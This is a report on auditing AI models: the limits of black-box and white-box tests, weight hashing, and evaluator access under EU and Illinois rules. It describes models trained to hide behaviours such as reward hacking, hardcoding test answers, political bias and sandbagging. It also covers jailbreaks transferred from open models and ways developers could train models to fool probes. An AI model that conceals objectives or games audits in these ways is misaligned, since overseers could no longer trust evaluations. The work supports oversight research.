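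A much simpler test of a few dozen quiz questions would also have separated the sycophantic models from the honest ones, without access to the weights or attention patterns. The sycophantic models agreed with the user every time, while the honest ones agreed with a wrong suggestion 16% to 23% of the time.

### Models trained to hide their behaviour

Questioning a model is less effective if it has learned to conceal what it does. In a 2025 "auditing game" run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a language model that had been trained to exploit flaws in the way training rewards answers, and to conceal this objective. Three of the teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The fourth, which did not find it, was the only team without access to the model's internals.

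This result supports fuller access, but only one team lacked it. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, it would be the team without access a quarter of the time. Access to a model's internals also lets auditors do many things besides reading weights. Later researchers have reused three techniques from the study: making the model write the user's next message, having it continue plain text outside the chat format, and adding random noise to its activations. The first two require control over the prompt format, and the third requires running the model with altered activations. None involves reading parameter values, so the result can't simply be attributed to weight reading.

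AuditBench allows a larger comparison, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

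| Added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion on varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, on varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the start of the model's reply, on varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were all black-box and used a second language model to supply varied prompts. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

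The agent may be part of the problem. One model passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. A tool that describes activations pointed to features for competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tool. Every model tested also had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless one.

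The most important limitation of AuditBench for weight reading is that it did not test the method. All five of its white-box tools work with activations. The original Llama model is publicly available, so an auditor could compute each altered version's weight difference, but none of the 13 sets of tools included it. AuditBench is therefore evidence about how useful activation tools currently are to an AI agent, but not about whether reading the weight difference would help.

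Black-box testing has failed in other cases. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperform. It is hard to tell from chat logs whether a model is hiding an ability or never had it.

### What the case for white-box access depends on

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. They compare a black-box audit to evaluating software without being able to read or modify its source code, although a trained network has no source code. Most of their argument concerns what an auditor can do by computing gradients, inspecting activations or training the model further, none of which requires interpreting the weights themselves.

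Gradients help an auditor search for cases that make a model fail. Without them, the auditor can estimate each input's effect by changing it slightly and getting a new prediction. That takes 21 predictions for a clinical network with 20 inputs, but 150,529 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. An auditor with the weights can calculate all those effects at once, using about as much computation as a few predictions. The auditor loses little by estimating when there are only 20 inputs, which is one reason Liu and Yang's result doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues.

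Text is harder to search because words can't change by tiny amounts, but an auditor can still use gradients to choose which words to replace. A black-box auditor can sometimes use gradients from another model. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from computing gradients on an openly available model and trying the resulting prompts on the closed models. This strengthens black-box tests, but it works only if the open and closed models share a weakness.

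Activations can reveal information that a model doesn't state. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refuses to reveal a secret about gender, but its activations carry strong signals for "female" during the refusal. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests for bias by shifting activations in a direction that represents a concept. The method often found substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test had found little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias, so the first test had apparently used the wrong questions.

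Casper and colleagues also hope to use activations to show that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence than a set of even-handed answers. It still wouldn't be proof, because a better classifier might find the information, and a rare trigger could go unnoticed.

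Auditors can look for dormant abilities by training a model further. Casper and colleagues cite work in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An auditor can train a copy of the model in the same way and see whether a dangerous skill comes back. This directly tests whether the skill was blocked or never learned, which language models couldn't tell from the weights in WeightBench. A skill that returns after very little training was probably there already. If it doesn't return, a different kind of training might still bring it back.

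For all three purposes, an auditor could send code to run on the developer's servers without seeing or copying the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, this arrangement permits everything that full white-box access does, except copying the parameters. So a developer can keep the weights private and still allow most of what makes white-box audits stronger.

A different potential advantage of reading weights is that the auditor doesn't have to choose an input first. Exact zeros in the Breakout network could rule out any influence from the bricks, and Khilar's method recovered trigger words without examples of them. Casper and colleagues expect a thorough understanding of a model's computations to give similar evidence against whole classes of failure, but they call scaling up such analysis an open challenge.

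## Weights as evidence in audit practice and law

A developer can let auditors use white-box methods without handing over the weights. But some audit questions are about the weight file itself, and an auditor can answer a few of them without interpreting any parameters.

### Identity and ancestry

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up about 140 gigabytes, and the widely used SHA-256 function computes a 64-character hash from it. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the deployed file has the same hash as the file the auditor tested, the auditor can treat the two as identical.

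Developers often keep changing a model until its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the one users eventually get. Matching hashes of the evaluated and released weights would rule out such a difference.

Different hashes are harder to interpret. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost the same. If the rounding procedure is fixed, the auditor can apply it to the tested file and check whether the result has the same hash as the developer's rounded file. The auditor should still test the rounded version, because number formats can matter a lot, as they did for some of the repaired radiotherapy networks.

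An auditor can also compare weights to investigate where a model came from. If two networks start from separate random weights, the values at matching positions are mostly unrelated. In a block of a million weights, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.001 in either direction. By contrast, if a model's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and fine-tuning changes them by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.001, the old and new weights will have a correlation of about 0.999. This is very strong evidence that one model came from the other or that both came from a third. A developer could hide the connection by reordering the hidden units, although an auditor might be able to match them up again.

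Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at different points in training, shows exactly which values changed. If a developer claims to have retrained only the last two layers, the auditor can confirm this by checking that every other parameter is unchanged. But the size of a change poorly predicts its effect. Kundu's most successful repair of the looping maths model changed fewer than one weight in 100,000.

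### Settings outside the file

Much of what determines the behaviour of the product users interact with is outside the weight file. One example is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, evaluators who can see the system prompt can better tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is following an instruction.

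Sampling settings can matter just as much. Kundu found that the unedited maths model scored far better at a higher temperature. Charnock and colleagues add that scaffolding, the software that builds prompts and manages an agent's repeated calls to the model, can significantly change performance even when the model stays the same. A developer can also loosen an output filter or give the model a new tool without changing the file's hash.

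An auditor could hash these other parts too, and record the hashes alongside the weights. That would at least show whether something had changed. But a hash covers only a stored copy, and a company could keep the approved copy on one server while answering its users from another.

### Access for outside evaluators

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three levels of access, each including everything in the previous one, and match each level to one of the standards the Code mentions.

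| Level | Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Queries before release, including to earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | State of the art | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, probabilities of output tokens, filter responses | At least 20 business days |
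| AL3 | More innovative | Activations, gradients and token scores; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to filters | More than 20 business days |

Each level also provides more information about the model. AL1 includes the system prompt, AL2 adds the sampling settings, and AL3 adds the design of the agent scaffolding. The researchers consider AL1 the minimum for signatories but acknowledge that others may read the Code differently.

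Even AL3, the highest proposed level, doesn't list the weight file. An evaluator at that level could use most methods that depend on running a model, but couldn't hash the file or multiply weight matrices unless the developer provided a tool for it. AL3 is therefore white-box in the usual sense but doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company can read the parameters.

Actual access has been more limited. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. The evaluation company Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI told METR, another evaluator, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results, but that statement alone didn't let METR check those results. So when a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model)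 from that period cites an outside evaluator, the finding is almost certainly based on the model's behaviour. Developers' own researchers can examine the weights, but outsiders can't repeat their analysis.

Some commenters on the Code wanted it to emphasize deep access less. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, proposed replacing the emphasis on white- and grey-box access with more flexible methods, such as outside contributions to a company's own tests and rewards for people who report faults. These methods could well find more faults per hour than inspecting weights, but they leave the developer in control of much of the evidence, which is a weakness if the audit is meant to detect deception.

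### What EU authorities can demand

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, the Commission had to rely largely on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access.

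Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or if the information from its provider is insufficient. The text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page lets the Commission request access through APIs (interfaces for sending queries from other software) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but doesn't mention weights.

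The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out detailed rules that list model weights among the things the Commission may request, along with the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. The access may include everything the provider gives its own employees. This access goes well beyond AL3 and would let the Commission compare the evaluated file with the one in service.

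The Regulation also requires the access to suit the evaluation's objectives. A demand for weights should be easy to justify when the Commission wants to check which model a company has deployed. It may be harder to justify when the Commission wants to look for hidden objectives, because no one has shown that reading a frontier model's weights can reveal them. The Commission could still argue that it needs the weights to run its own tests on its own computers, without the provider watching.

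Different rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in some medical devices or in hiring. The table compares the two groups of authorities that check these systems.

| Authority | Ordinary access | Access as a last resort |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities, which supervise systems in use | Documentation; training, validation and testing data | Source code |
| Notified bodies, which certify some systems before sale | The same | The trained model, "including its relevant parameters" |

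According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, to get access to source code, a market surveillance authority must show that it needs the code to assess the system and that checks based on data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. According to the Commission's *Annex VII* page, in a version from before the 2026 amendments, a notified body must likewise exhaust all other reasonable means before getting access to parameters.

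This order makes sense for systems like the small clinical networks, where black-box tests found the planted flaws just as well. It makes less sense when searching for rare triggers, because an auditor can always try more inputs and so never quite exhausts black-box testing. Oddly, the body certifying a system may also see its parameters, while the authority investigating it later has an explicit right only to its source code. Most engineers would not use "source code" to include the weights, though a lawyer could argue that it does.

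No one will test these provisions soon. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk systems now apply only from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

The AI Office has begun using its powers over general-purpose models, starting with requests for documents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate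 the models under Article 92, and could ask for weights as part of that evaluation.

### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement in Senate Bill 315 starts in 2028. The requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Similar laws in California and New York don't require an audit.

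The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for this, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises without copying them or taking notes. Whether those materials include the weights will probably depend on what the developer has promised. For example, if the developer states in its published safety framework that it monitors a model's activations for signs of deception, the auditor may need access to the running model to confirm this.

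The law firms' summaries mention weights only as something to protect. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. If the developer recorded a hash of the weights file when training finished, the auditor can recompute it to check whether anyone has altered the file. Copying the file doesn't change its hash, so evidence about theft has to come from access records.

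Developers can also give evaluators early access without triggering the law's release requirements. In the version passed by the Illinois General Assembly, making a model available to others mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it.

Outsiders may see little of the resulting evidence. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends redacted copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. If an auditor did base a conclusion on the weights, other experts might be unable to repeat the analysis or even learn how the auditor did it.

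### The precedent of source code

Lawyers had a similar debate earlier about ordinary software. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that an automated decision process is fair.

Source code may be insufficient because even experts can't always tell from a program how it will behave. Reading the code also doesn't show that the organisation used that program for a particular decision. For instance, a lottery program may look fair while its operator runs it repeatedly until a preferred name comes up. Both problems are worse for a neural network. The code that runs a language model mainly describes the architecture, so a harmless model and a backdoored one can have identical code. A regulator who receives only the source code therefore lacks the weights that training produced.

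Disclosure may be unnecessary because cryptography offers another route. The organisation first commits to its program by publishing a value much like a hash, which reveals nothing useful but prevents it from switching programs later. It can then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For a model, the statement could be:

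there are weights W such that hash(W) = the published value, and f(W, x) = y

Here x is a user's input, y is the answer they received and f is the model's architecture. The proof would show that the committed weights produced this answer, without the developer revealing the weights. If sampling is random, the developer also has to commit to the random numbers.

Kroll and colleagues were mainly interested in whether an organisation applies one fixed rule to everyone. Such proofs are well suited to checking this, but they don't show that the rule is good. A committed model could give a discriminatory answer, and the proof would confirm only that the answer came from those weights. The amount of computation required is also still a problem for large models. Charnock and colleagues expect that zero-knowledge proofs and similar tools will need to become more efficient before companies can use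 them reliably at scale.

### Claims that tests can't settle

Some governance documents ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape human control. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't provide it (*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, 2026). They compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that independent evaluators normally have, and found that many assume evaluators can check more than this access allows. They had verified only four of the 21 against the original text, and some ratings depend on their judgement. They also say that evaluators have only behavioural access under current law, but they wrote before the July regulation, and this is now out of date for the Commission, at least on paper.

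Their central argument is that a model that conceals an objective during testing can leave exactly the same record as a model that never had one. Let p be the chance that a model has a hidden objective before testing, m the chance that such a model passes the tests, and h the chance that an honest model passes. After a pass, the chance of a hidden objective is

p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·h)

If concealment is perfect, m equals h and the result is p, so the auditor learns nothing. But concealment may be imperfect. The best black-box tool in AuditBench exposed the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs. If that rate applied to a model with a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and honest models always passed, a pass would lower the chance to about 4.5%. That is useful evidence but far from proof, and a more capable model might hide its objective better.

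Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a certain skill or treats demographic groups differently. For the harder claims, they propose a voluntary pilot in which developers supply three more kinds of evidence. Their example is a model that should refuse to help with biological weapons.

| Evidence | What the developer shows | Minimum result |
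|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of activations predicts which requests call for a refusal | AUROC of 0.95 |
| Activation patching | Disabling certain components makes refusals drop sharply | 1.5 standard deviations |
| Comparison before and after safety training | The probe's direction or the components' role appeared during that training | Any positive difference |

An independent party would fix these minimums in advance, and the evaluator would publish the outcome even if the evidence fell short. A fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single high-end chip, would keep the evaluator from searching endlessly for a favourable or unfavourable result.

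All three kinds of evidence depend on running the model. The last one compares two sets of parameters through the activations they produce. So even under a proposal to look inside models for governance, evaluators wouldn't read behaviour from the weights.

Critics could say that this would replace one kind of weak evidence with another that only looks more scientific. A probe can predict refusals without detecting what causes them, and a developer could train a model to produce activations that satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu reply that faking three kinds of evidence at once is harder, and that governments should narrow the claims they demand if the pilot fails. The reply is reasonable, but the three kinds aren't fully independent, since a developer who knows the minimums could train for all of them together.

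The pilot is also limited to claims that an evaluator can check on a set of examples, such as "the model refuses these requests". "The model has no hidden objective" isn't such a claim, so the pilot doesn't directly address the cases that Seth and Sankarapu consider most serious. Evaluators might still learn from it how reliable the methods are on easier questions.

Other critics note that regulators in aviation and medicine accept safety arguments built largely on testing. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers in those fields understand the likely failures much better, and that physics or chemistry limits what can happen. Others propose controlling the deployment so that even a misaligned model can do little damage, for example by restricting its permissions. An auditor can test such restrictions without knowing the model's objectives, but the results support a claim about the whole system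 only while those restrictions remain in place.

### Giving access without giving away the weights

Developers have good reason to protect their weights, since anyone with a copy could run the model without its filters or train away its safeguards. OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations* summarises a policy brief by the think tank Pour Demain. The brief recommends combining black-box tests and documentation with "de facto white-box" access, in which the parameters stay with the developer.

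This doesn't protect the parameters completely. A linear layer computes y = W·x, so an evaluator who can choose a layer's inputs and see its outputs can work out W. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, 1,000 independent inputs are enough. Even output scores can reveal the model's internal width. If a model computes the scores for its whole vocabulary from a list of 4,096 internal numbers, those scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, which an evaluator can count after collecting enough answers. A developer can limit the number of queries, monitor them or provide only the results of agreed analyses, but each restriction makes the evaluation less flexible.

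A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, offers stronger protection: it is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. The hardware can also sign a statement of which program and files it has loaded. If that statement includes the hash of the weights, the evaluator can link the test results to a particular file. The same technique could link the approved file to the answers users receive, if the company also runs its public service in enclaves.

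Model size is the main obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu consider enclaves practical today for probes and smaller patching experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for models above 405 billion, because the overhead is prohibitive. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes, so they need at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the enclave must also protect the connections between those chips. Charnock and colleagues add that current enclaves are inconvenient because they require all parties to be online at the same time.

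Developers and evaluators also disagree about whether developers should be able to monitor evaluations. Developers want detailed logs of what evaluators do so that they can detect attempts to extract the weights, but evaluators want to keep their tests secret because a developer who knows them could train the model to pass. The EU's July regulation favors evaluators by letting the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access. An enclave might satisfy both sides if it recorded the evaluator's activity in a sealed log that the developer could open only after the evaluation.
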